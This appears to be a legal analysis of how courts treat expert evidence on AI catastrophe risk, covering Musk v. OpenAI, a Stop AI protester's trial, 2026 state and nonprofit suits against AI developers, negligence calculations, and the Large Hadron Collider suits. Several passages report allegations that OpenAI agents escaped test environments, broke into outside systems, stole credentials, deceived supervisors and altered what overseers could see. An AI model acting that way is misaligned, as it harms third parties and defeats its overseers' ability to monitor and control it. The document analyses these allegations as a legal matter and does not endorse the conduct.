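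Russell had testified in a deposition on 2 December 2025, and PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes several of his replies. Asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the extinction risk, he said it was very difficult, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work". He mentioned a 25% estimate from the economist Daron Acemoglu and said he did not know its basis, other than Acemoglu's best guess. He placed the estimates of several leading AI scientists and company heads in the same range. The quoted replies do not contain the 1 to 3% figure, and the only number Russell argues for in them is a limit on acceptable risk. He thought people would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million a year, comparable with the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards.

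If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is a constant r, the chance of one within ten years is 1 − (1 − r)^10, which is about 10% when r is 1% and about 26% when r is 3%. Constant risk is a strong assumption here, because Russell's opinion was about what could happen if the risks were not addressed, and both the technology and the safeguards would presumably change over ten years.

OpenAI's lawyer may have arrived at the figure by using the same formula in reverse to convert ten-year estimates into a yearly rate. A 25% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 2.8% a year, and a 10% risk is about 1% a year. If so, both sides were discussing the same estimates from other people and disagreed only about whether Russell had endorsed them. This is a guess, and Acemoglu's 25% may refer to some other period.

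How the risk was expressed would have mattered to a jury, because a 3% yearly risk of extinction may sound tolerable when the equivalent one-in-four chance within a decade does not. A yearly risk of 1 to 3% would be one to three million times the limit that Russell considered acceptable.

The deposition makes the judge's first reason easy to defend, because an expert who doesn't know how somebody arrived at 25% cannot show that a reliable method produced it. But Russell did not really need the number to argue that nobody had given a reason to believe the risk was anywhere near an acceptable level. That argument is about the burden of proof, and it would work better before a licensing body than in Musk's lawsuit.

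### What the jury heard

The order left some doubt about what Russell could still say. It excluded his whole opinion on catastrophe, but both of the judge's reasons concerned the borrowed probabilities, and Russell's summary of the opinion contained no probabilities. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, prepared a slide that referred to the risk of a catastrophic event, and OpenAI objected on 30 April before the jury came in. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo read the order as barring only numerical estimates, and that the judge told him Russell could not discuss a catastrophic or extinction event at all.

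AP reported that Gonzalez Rogers said, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Molo said it was ironic that OpenAI, which says it cares about AI safety, wanted to keep the jury from hearing about the risk of extinction. The judge replied that it was also ironic that Musk was developing the same technology. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) adds that she thought a federal court might one day hold a trial about whether AI had damaged humanity.

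Molo's reading of the order was reasonable, but the ruling probably did little harm to Musk's case. It excluded the opinion that unaddressed risks "could become potentially catastrophic", which was too hedged to be of much help in deciding what OpenAI owed to its charitable mission.

Russell testified on 4 May, at $5,000 an hour. He told the jury about racial and gender discrimination by AI systems, job losses, misinformation, and emotional attachments to chatbots that lead some users into psychosis. He also said that whichever company developed AGI first would have a growing lead over everyone else. According to TechYes' *Individual vs. systemic risk* (2026), Musk's lawyers had used 20 of their 30 minutes of questioning before Russell said anything that particularly concerned OpenAI. When he predicted that job losses would accelerate, a defence lawyer objected that this was speculative,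 and the judge told Musk's side to move on. She also struck out a remark about Mythos, a model made by Anthropic, as outside the scope of his testimony.

The jury heard about extinction despite the limits. Musk had already testified that AI "could also kill everyone" when explaining why he had wanted a charitable AI laboratory. An ordinary witness can describe his own motives without being an expert on whether his fears are justified. According to AP, Russell also said that the winner-take-all struggle over AI was itself threatening humanity, which comes close to the opinion that the judge had excluded. It is hard to let an expert describe a race to build a dangerous technology without jurors thinking about the possible outcomes.

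In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers established that Russell was not directly evaluating the company's corporate structure or specific safety policies, according to PoweredByAI's *Elon Musk’s only AI expert witness at the OpenAI trial* (2026). They had already failed to exclude him on this ground, so they used it to reduce the weight of his evidence. The point was a good one, and eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) also concluded that his testimony stopped short of the central legal question. An expert who had compared OpenAI's safety testing before and after it took outside investment would have been more useful to Musk, if the records supported his case.

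The jury never had to decide how much of this testimony to believe, because it found that Musk had sued too late. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that the nine jurors reached this unanimous finding on 18 May in less than two hours, after 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses. Musk had missed a three-year time limit, and the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that she said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding.

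Russell's testimony had no bearing on the time limit, which depended on what Musk knew and when. On the claim against Microsoft, for example, the company's lawyer confronted Musk with his September 2020 social media post, which said that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The verdict therefore does not indicate whether Russell persuaded anyone, or whether testimony about extinction would have changed the result.

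### The Kaufmyn trial

Wynd Kaufmyn is an organiser of Stop AI, a group that wants companies to stop developing AGI. On 22 February 2025, Stop AI protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. The police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. Kaufmyn and the others refused, and prosecutors charged her with misdemeanours that could have put her in jail for up to a year.

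Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. In California, the defendant has to prove that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided, actually and reasonably believed the act was necessary, and did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

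Kaufmyn wanted evidence from Altman, who had said that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". Her lawyer subpoenaed him, but the court quashed the subpoena in December 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). When the trial began, Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it, and the judge had not yet ruled on the necessity defence. She expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed the defence, and fewer if not.

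The jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse (Local News Matters, *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters*, 10 June 2026). The San Francisco District Attorney's announcement, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026), does not mention the necessity defence or any expert on AI. It is unclear whether the judge allowed the defence or whether the jury heard expert evidence about AI risk.

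Without that information, the conviction cannot count as a finding about AI. If the judge barred the defence, the jury had no reason to consider how dangerous AI is. If the judge allowed it, the jurors may have accepted that AI is very dangerous but decided that Kaufmyn had legal ways to oppose it.

An AI expert could have helped with only part of this defence. Someone like Russell could have testified that many specialists take the risk seriously, which would support the claim that Kaufmyn's fear was reasonable. The emergency requirement would have been much harder to meet, because even a 26% chance of catastrophe over ten years is not obviously an emergency on a particular day in February. A computer scientist also has no special knowledge of whether locking one company's door makes a catastrophe less likely, or whether a lawsuit or a sidewalk protest would have done as much good.

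Courts have refused the necessity defence to political protesters before. In United States v. Schoon (1991), demonstrators had disrupted a tax office in Arizona because they opposed American policy in El Salvador. The Ninth Circuit held that the defence is never available to people who break one law to protest something else. State judges in San Francisco do not have to follow that decision, but Kaufmyn would have faced much the same objection, since she was not protesting against the law of trespass.

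### How far the rulings reach

Neither case binds any other court. Other judges may find Gonzalez Rogers's order persuasive, but those hearing the California and Florida suits against OpenAI will apply their own states' rules of evidence. Juries don't give reasons for a guilty verdict, so other judges have no reasoning to follow.

Her objection to second-hand probabilities is the part of the order most likely to matter in other cases, because it does not depend on what the case is about. An expert who repeats other people's extinction estimates without being able to explain them would face the same objection at a negligence trial. Lawyers can avoid this fairly easily by choosing an expert who has made their own estimate, or by leaving the numbers out.

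The ruling on prejudice depends much more on the claim. Rule 403 requires a judge to weigh the value of evidence against the harm it may do, and extinction risk had little value as proof in a dispute about a charity. If a state instead asked a court to stop a company from training a new model because the model might escape human control, the state would have to prove the danger itself, and an expert's opinion about the size of that danger would be some of the most relevant evidence. With no jury, the judge would also have less reason to worry about prejudice.

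Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whether an expert's own probability of catastrophe could be reliable enough under Rule 702. OpenAI argued that the opinion was unreliable, but she could exclude it without deciding that once Musk's side had said the numbers were not Russell's. To estimate such a probability, a specialist might start with the measured rate at which a developer's models break out of test environments, then estimate the chance that staff would fail to notice and the chance that an escaped model could do lasting damage. Opposing lawyers could test each step, but the later ones would still be open to the objection in Joiner that the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide.

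Claimants may get more use out of the opinion she admitted, which was that AI presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction unless people learn to control it better. Its admission shows that a federal judge will let a well-qualified expert tell a jury that AI is dangerous, even if the expert has not examined the defendant's own models. But in her written reasons for admitting it, she addressed relevance, prejudice and Russell's qualifications, and did not examine his method, which a developer would surely attack first if its liability depended on the opinion.

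## What would experts have to prove in the lawsuits now pending against AI developers?

Unlike Musk's claims against OpenAI, several suits now before state courts depend at least partly on how dangerous AI is, because the claimants want judges to restrict how developers train and test new models.

### The suits and where they stand

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. Most of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concern ChatGPT's users, including children whose data OpenAI allegedly collected without parental consent. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge there ruled that she lacked jurisdiction and sent it back, as Mealey's reported in September in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

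Uthmeier's motion of 28 September for a temporary injunction deals much more with loss of control. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) describes it at length, including the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian government website, and attempted intrusions at the US Department of Commerce. Uthmeier wants OpenAI to get independent approval for new models, keep minors off ChatGPT, and stop the chatbot from using first-person language. The judge had not ruled when FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* described the motion, and there appears to have been no ruling since.

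On 14 October, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and misled consumers about its safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). One of the orders they want concerns frontier risk. It would bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to CNA's *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*. Texas has brought a similar consumer-protection suit, described in FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

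California's suit of 16 November is the most closely tied to an actual loss of control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and for weeks missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

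Four nonprofit groups went further on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Public Citizen, one of the four, announced the suit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped". California normally gives a defendant 30 days after service to respond, so the companies' formal answers may not be due yet. Unlike the state, the groups must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging under California's unfair competition law. The state's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to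 deal with the practice.

Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI in federal court over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI first replied that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. The claimants then amended their suits, and *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 25 November that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too. On such a motion, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law gives a remedy for them, so no expert will testify if OpenAI wins.

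### What each claim requires

The table simplifies the main legal theories because their details vary between states. Unfair competition has two rows because it covers two different wrongs, misleading people and treating them unfairly.

| Theory | What the claimant must prove | Parts that need an expert | Parts that records or ordinary witnesses can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance | The defendant caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, affecting many people | How likely and how serious future incidents are; whether they outweigh the value of the activity | Past intrusions and their victims |
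| Unfair competition: deception | A statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Whether a technical claim was false | What the company said and to whom |
| Unfair competition: unfairness (Florida's version) | Consumers suffered substantial injury, could not reasonably avoid it, and got no benefit that outweighs it | The size of the injury and of the benefits | What users knew and what choices they had |
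| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, and this caused damage | What a careful developer would have done; causation | What the company knew; often the damage. The judge decides whether there was a duty |
| Design defect | A product's design was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or its risks outweigh its benefits, and the defect caused harm | Risks and benefits; whether a safer design was feasible; causation | How consumers used the product and what they expected |

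Deception claims require the least from an expert on AI risk. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. A security engineer with access to the logs could say whether that was true without predicting anything. The eight states can use the same approach with ChatGPT, since their core allegation, as described in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), is that OpenAI marketed the product as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children to serious risks.

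A finding of deception most naturally leads to an order to stop deceiving people. A company could comply by telling customers that its test environments leak, and carry on training. A state that wants to restrict the training itself has to rely more on nuisance or unfairness, and both require the judge to weigh danger against benefit. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the danger to companies, public bodies and people online. OpenAI will presumably reply by citing the value of its models, while California will want to count as benefits only the money and time that OpenAI saved by testing them unsafely, a narrower comparison that is much easier for the state to win.

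Extinction risk fits awkwardly into product law, as Florida's design defect count shows. The Florida Attorney General pleads that OpenAI and Altman released ChatGPT despite knowing of its potential to cause harm, including, "according to them", human extinction, and that these dangers outweigh any benefit. But most such warnings concern future systems far more capable than people, so Florida would need an expert to explain how the chatbot it calls defective carries that risk. The complaint's next paragraph, about deaths and self-harm in Florida, offers a much stronger basis for the claim. Florida also lists safer alternatives, such as listening to the company's own scientists and not dissolving its safety teams. These are management practices, so an engineer would still have to describe a safer design for ChatGPT and show that OpenAI could have built it.

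### General and specific causation

Courts in drug and chemical cases ask whether the substance can cause this kind of harm (general causation) and whether it did so in this case (specific causation). The expert in Engilis failed on specific causation because he could not properly rule out another cause of one man's leukaemia.

The Hugging Face attack settles the general question of whether AI agents can cause this kind of harm, because OpenAI's agents did break in. To establish specific causation, forensic investigators have to connect each intrusion to a particular company's agents and to a particular failure, which can be slow. According to WPTV, OpenAI agents disrupted RubyGems, a service for software developers, in May, and it took months for anyone to discover whose agents they were. Florida also alleges that the agents developed ways to change what their human supervisors could see.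 If so, an expert who relies on the logs would first have to show that the agents had not altered them.

Even the number of agents is uncertain. Florida's motion gives a figure of more than 500, while IBTimes UK reports about 700, citing California's filings. The number could affect the penalty, because California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 700 agents counts as one violation, each defendant would owe $1.75 million, a small sum for OpenAI. If each misled customer counts as one, a million customers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant.

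General and specific causation are both hard to prove in the shooting cases. For general causation, an expert would have to show that a chatbot's answers can make a person more likely to attack, or make an attack deadlier. For specific causation, a psychiatrist might study the accused man's conversations and history to judge whether he would have attacked anyway. Someone with tactical experience might assess whether the answers about weapons and locations increased the number of victims. OpenAI's point about factual information is partly an argument about causation, since a gunman could have found the same facts elsewhere. Percentages like those in the hospital example could help here, but nobody can ethically run the experiment that would produce them.

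Florida's evidence about teenagers may have cause and effect reversed. WPTV reports that Uthmeier cites research in which teenagers who spend more time on ChatGPT are lonelier, but lonely teenagers may simply use chatbots more. To show that ChatGPT makes them lonelier, an expert would need studies that follow the same teenagers over time, or experiments that change how much they use the chatbot. To get an order protecting children generally, the state probably has to prove only general causation, meaning that ChatGPT can cause such harm. Damages for particular children would also require proof that it harmed them.

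For a catastrophe that has not happened, there is no specific causation to prove, and any opinion on general causation is a forecast. An expert could cite, as real evidence, agents that stole credentials, coordinated and deceived their supervisors. The expert would then have to explain how a future model would go from such behavior to permanent escape and mass casualties, despite people trying to stop it. The objection in *Joiner*, that the gap between data and conclusion is too great, applies fully to that explanation.

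### The developers' own words

For evidence of that danger, the claimants' lawyers have so far relied heavily on people at the companies. Their material falls into several groups.

Executives and directors have warned publicly about AI. Uthmeier quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board. Christiano wrote of "a meaningful risk" that people would soon lose control of AI permanently and disastrously, and he did not think OpenAI was on course to make that risk acceptable. The nonprofits quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

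Before selling shares to the public, a US company must file a registration statement that describes the risks to investors. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other claimants cite Anthropic's amended statement of 10 November, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

Developers have also disclosed incidents. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI itself provided the count of more than 80 losses of control. The company also described the Hugging Face attack as evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can now "work around technical controls" and take dangerous actions that no human directed, the Los Angeles Times reports.

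Finally, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" on leaving Anthropic in September, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*.

Most of this would be hearsay if a lawyer offered it against a party unconnected to the speaker. The usual objection to hearsay is that the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker, but a company has little basis for that objection when the speaker is its own chief executive, whom it can call to explain the remark. Courts therefore admit a party's own statements against it without asking whether the speaker had first-hand knowledge or a reliable method. When a lawyer quotes Altman's speech to the United Nations, Altman is not testifying as an expert, so Rule 702 and its state equivalents do not apply. A judge may still exclude the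 statement as irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial.

But this route may not cover several of the most striking quotations. A statement counts only against the party that made it, so the nonprofits can use Amodei's 25% against Anthropic but need something else for Google and Meta. They also quote an essay from February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The essay can be admitted against Altman in Florida, where he is personally a defendant. He is not a defendant in the nonprofits' case, and OpenAI can object there that he was not speaking for a company that did not yet exist.

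Employees' statements are even harder to use as evidence. Under the federal rule and Florida's, an employee's remark is admissible against the employer if it concerns the employee's work and was made while the employee worked there. Coxon had already left OpenAI, so Florida would have to call Coxon as a witness. Coxon could describe what happened inside the company but would need to qualify as an expert to say how dangerous AI is. WPTV reports that Uthmeier also cites a former OpenAI employee, now at Anthropic, who thinks there is a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. That estimate is not an admission by OpenAI either, because the employee had left. California is stricter and generally admits only statements by people with authority to speak for the company. The chief scientist probably has that authority, but an ordinary engineer posting online does not. Whether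 Christiano's warning qualifies is arguable, especially if he wrote it before he joined the board.

Courts generally do not let a claimant prove carelessness by showing that the defendant later fixed the problem, because that would discourage repairs. OpenAI has said since July that it is building "more isolated" test environments. California could still use that change to show that better isolation was possible, if OpenAI denies it.

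### What a chief executive's estimate proves

These statements are strong evidence of knowledge. In Florida, a business that knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive faces a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. A company whose leaders warned for years of AI-powered cyberattacks will struggle to argue that one was unforeseeable, whether or not the warnings were accurate.

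Amodei's 25% is weak evidence of the actual probability. He stated no method for it, so nobody can check it, and "really, really badly" could include many outcomes short of extinction. He can testify that he was expressing concern rather than reporting a calculation. An admission, unlike a formal concession in a lawsuit, isn't binding, and the fact-finder may give it very little weight. His number also describes the future of AI as a whole, while the judge needs to know how much danger comes from one company's conduct and how much of that danger an order would remove.

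An executive's warning that a product could end the world may be against the company's interest, which makes it more believable, but it also advertises how powerful the product is. Lawyers write securities filings partly to protect the company from investors who might later complain that nobody warned them, so the filings list remote risks along with likely ones. Anthropic's warning about insurance deserves to be taken seriously as a statement about how large the harm could be, but it gives no probability for that harm.

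### The developers' answers

OpenAI's main public reply to California is that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In negligence law, this is an argument from custom. Customary practice is relevant but not conclusive evidence of what a careful company does. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that would have picked up a weather warning, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an entire industry can be careless. An expert for California would therefore do better to show that effective isolation was available and affordable than to show that OpenAI was worse than its rivals.

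The company's point is stronger against an injunction. If OpenAI stops training and its competitors continue, the total danger may fall only slightly. Uthmeier called his motion a rare one whose targets "have publicly endorsed it", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. That is not quite right, because OpenAI asks for rules that cover the whole industry. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still object when a court forces it alone to do so. The nonprofits partly avoid this problem by suing five developers at once, but none of the five is in China.

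OpenAI has also argued that fears about the future are not an injury. It did so in Hawaii, where a man asked a federal court to stop the company from operating in the state, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). The argument is less persuasive now that the company's agents have broken into other people's systems. Those incidents make further intrusions look likely, but they are much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction.

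On benefits, the Los Angeles Times quotes an older essay in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue that the future is safer if power is "broadly distributed" and society can adapt, as it did to cars with better roads and seat belts. If OpenAI relies on this argument in court, it will need an expert too, because the claim that releasing powerful models makes people safer is a prediction about society, and running an AI company does not make someone's prediction reliable.

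### Evidence before trial

Federal judges deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction may rely on hearsay and on written declarations, which are statements signed under penalty of perjury. When an expert's method has weaknesses, many judges give the opinion less weight rather than exclude it. Florida's judges have somewhat less freedom. When both sides have notice, they normally hold a hearing and take evidence, and appeals courts expect them to make specific findings of fact before granting an injunction.

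The greatest loss is time for cross-examination. The doctor in Engilis admitted the gap in his reasoning only under questioning, and Stuart Russell explained in a deposition how little he knew about the basis for other people's extinction estimates. In a declaration, both could have written confidently and left those problems out. The opposing side can file a declaration in reply, but the judge may then have two well-qualified experts who contradict each other on paper. In Florida, more than two months have passed since the motion, so OpenAI's lawyers can fairly ask to question the state's witnesses before the ruling.

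Uthmeier argues that he needs to prove less than a private claimant. According to WPTV, he contends that when a statute authorises the state to seek an injunction to protect the public, the state must show that it is substantially likely to win but need not separately prove irreparable harm or that money would be an inadequate remedy. Tom's Hardware reports that the motion calls this a "clear legal right" to relief. The complaint alleges irreparable injury anyway, presumably as a precaution.

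If the judge agrees, Florida could get some of what it wants without an expert on catastrophe. Marketing materials and a child-safety expert might be enough for an order about advertising to minors. An order halting model development would require more, because an injunction should fit the violation that justifies it. Florida would need to connect the training of new models to an unfair practice, and its own definition of unfairness requires substantial injury that benefits do not outweigh. The state would therefore need much the same evidence as if it had to prove irreparable harm.

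Other courts vary in how much they help a government claimant. The US Supreme Court refused in Starbucks v. McKinney (2024) to relax the usual test for a federal labour agency, because Congress had not clearly told courts to. That ruling doesn't bind Florida's courts on a Florida statute. In California, a government body that is reasonably likely to win under such a statute gets a presumption that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can overcome it by showing it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and the judge must then compare the actual harms. OpenAI could probably show that a long halt to training would do it grave harm, and the judge would then need expert evidence to make that comparison.

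### The Learned Hand calculation

In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of how much care the law requires. A person is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, it is more useful to define P as the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. Juries make this comparison, though they rarely see the formula.

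Comparing the cost of a precaution with the losses it would prevent works well for ordinary escapes. Suppose a developer runs 300 large experiments a year, one in 100 leads to an attack on an outside company, and each attack costs the victim $10 million. The expected loss is $30 million a year. Better isolation that prevented two thirds of the attacks would save $20 million, so a developer that refuses to spend $12 million on it is careless. An expert could take the rate of attacks from logs, the losses from victims' accounts and the cost of isolation from suppliers. Opposing experts might disagree about each figure, but they would have records on which to base their estimates.

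Suppose an independent review of a new model would delay it by three months, at a cost to the developer of $5 billion, and the feared catastrophe would kill a million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use when they assess safety rules, L is $10 trillion.

| How much the review reduces the chance of catastrophe | Expected loss avoided | Compared with the $5 billion burden |
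|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | 20 times as large |
| 1 in 2,000 | $5 billion | Equal |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | One fiftieth |

Two experts could agree on the cost of the delay (B) and the number of deaths (L) and still reach opposite conclusions, because one thinks the reduction in risk (P) is 1 in 100 and the other thinks it is 1 in 100,000. Anthropic's securities filing bears on L, and OpenAI's accounts bear on B, but no log or invoice contains P, so the claimant has to get it from an expert.

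Amodei's estimate does not settle whether the developer should have paid for the review, even if it is read, generously to the claimants, as a 25% chance of this catastrophe. The answer also depends on the model's share of that danger and the fraction of that share the review would remove, and he gave neither figure. If the model accounts for 1% of the danger and the review would remove a tenth of that share, the review reduces the probability of catastrophe by 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 4,000. It then avoids an expected loss of $2.5 billion and is not worth its cost. If the model accounts for 5% of the danger and the review would still remove a tenth of its share, the review avoids an expected loss of $12.5 billion and the developer should have paid for it.

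A negligence claim also requires that someone has already been harmed, so a court will not apply the formula to a future catastrophe in such a claim. But judges make a similar comparison when they decide whether a nuisance is unreasonable, whether an unfair practice's benefits outweigh its harm, or whether a product's risks exceed its usefulness. In any of these claims, a claimant who relies on a future catastrophe would need its probability, which is still missing. California has an easier task as long as it relies mainly on intrusions that have already happened.

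### Experts as part of the order

Experts would help the judge decide whether to restrict OpenAI. If the judge granted Florida's request for third-party approval, experts would also decide when OpenAI could train its next model. Legislators sometimes give regulators similar licensing powers, but here a judge would create the power for one company, for as long as the case lasts.

It is unclear from published accounts of the motion who would choose the third party. OpenAI could pick a firm that depends on its business, while an approver chosen by Uthmeier may owe its position to the company's opponent in court. Microsoft's antitrust settlement with the US government offers a workable compromise. Under the 2002 judgment, the government's side chose one software expert, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose a third. Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it access to source code. But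 the committee only monitored whether Microsoft obeyed a detailed order, and its members could not testify about their work. Florida's approver would have far more power, because it could stop a product that no court had yet found unlawful.

The standard for approval is a bigger problem. An injunction must describe in reasonable detail what the defendant may not do, because disobeying it is contempt of court. "Independent approval" doesn't specify what evidence OpenAI would need to satisfy the approver. Altman's phrase, "an extremely strong case" that people can keep a model under control, is a sensible aim, but experts would interpret it differently. The judge could make the standard more definite by requiring particular tests, a maximum rate of escapes and a deadline for the approver's decision, with a right to bring disagreements back to court. Each of those details would need its own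 expert evidence, which the judge would have to hear before granting the injunction.

The eight states' condition is harder to satisfy. No accepted test can show that a self-improving model is aligned with human values, and people disagree about what those values are. A cautious expert might never certify any model, which would turn the condition into a ban. Different state courts could also appoint different experts, and one might approve a model that another rejects. Tom's Hardware notes that the provision Florida relies on makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", so even a strict approver in Highlands County might have no power over models that OpenAI trains elsewhere.

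## How should a court weigh a small chance of an enormous harm?

The closest precedent for the AI cases is a group of suits, beginning in 2008, over a physics experiment. The claimants feared that the experiment could end the world, but they had no reliable estimate of how likely that was.

### The suits to stop the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, smashes protons together. In March 2008, six months before CERN first switched it on, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who had no lawyer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it. According to the court's decision in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), they feared that the collider would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, a "strangelet" that would convert all ordinary matter into another form, or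 a magnetic monopole that would set off a runaway reaction.

Both sides filed written expert evidence. Wagner (2008), in *The Official Act against CERN*, an affidavit prepared for the case, described himself as a nuclear physicist. He had a biology degree with a minor in physics, a law degree, and experience in cosmic-ray research and radiation safety. CERN's main assurance, repeated in its *Safety of the LHC*, was that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions than the collider's throughout the Earth's lifetime. Wagner objected that anything dangerous made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while the collider might make something slow enough for gravity to hold. This was a fair point, and physicists answered it by studying very dense stars, which would stop the fast particles too.

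His estimate of the risk was much worse. Nobody could show that the chance of disaster was 0% or 100%, so he put it halfway between, at 50%. By that reasoning, each of the three disasters has a 50% chance of happening, and if they are independent, the Earth has a one in eight chance of surviving.

For the government, Bruce Strauss, a Department of Energy manager, submitted CERN's own safety report, which found no basis for concern. Three physicists, Sheldon Glashow, Frank Wilczek and Richard Wilson, filed an amicus brief. Judge Helen Gillmor at first refused it because nothing showed that they had been involved in writing it, then accepted it once they supplied affidavits.

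Gillmor never had to choose between these experts. The claimants relied on a statute that requires an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action". The United States had paid $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council, so she dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The collider had been running for months when the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). The appeals court ruled on a different ground, that Wagner lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to bring the case. Its short ruling isn't binding precedent.

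Suits in Europe also failed. A Swiss court dismissed one because a treaty gives CERN immunity, and the European Court of Human Rights refused emergency measures by email, without giving reasons. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closest to addressing the science in February 2010, when it declined to hear a complaint. It reasoned that a claimant must explain coherently how the experiment could cause the alleged harm, even if that harm is the destruction of the Earth, and that a general distrust of physical laws is not enough.

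### Judging the experts instead of the physics

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) is about what a judge should have done if one of these suits had reached the merits. Johnson, a law professor, doubted that a judge could check the physics. A hearing on a preliminary injunction can take place ten days after the defendant receives notice. The central safety paper, by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, was so difficult that a senior CERN theorist seemed to doubt whether physicists from other fields could follow it. Johnson had far more time to study the subject than a judge would, and still couldn't say who was right.

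The Daubert test did not help much either. The only experiment that could confirm the claimants' theory would destroy the Earth. Years of safe operation would not disprove it, because in some scenarios a black hole would grow unnoticed for a long time. General acceptance meant acceptance by particle physicists, and CERN said that half of the world's particle physicists used its laboratory. Mangano and all five members of CERN's safety group worked in its theory division, and Giddings had an approved visiting position there. Johnson thought a drug company that relied on a safety panel like this would cause a scandal.

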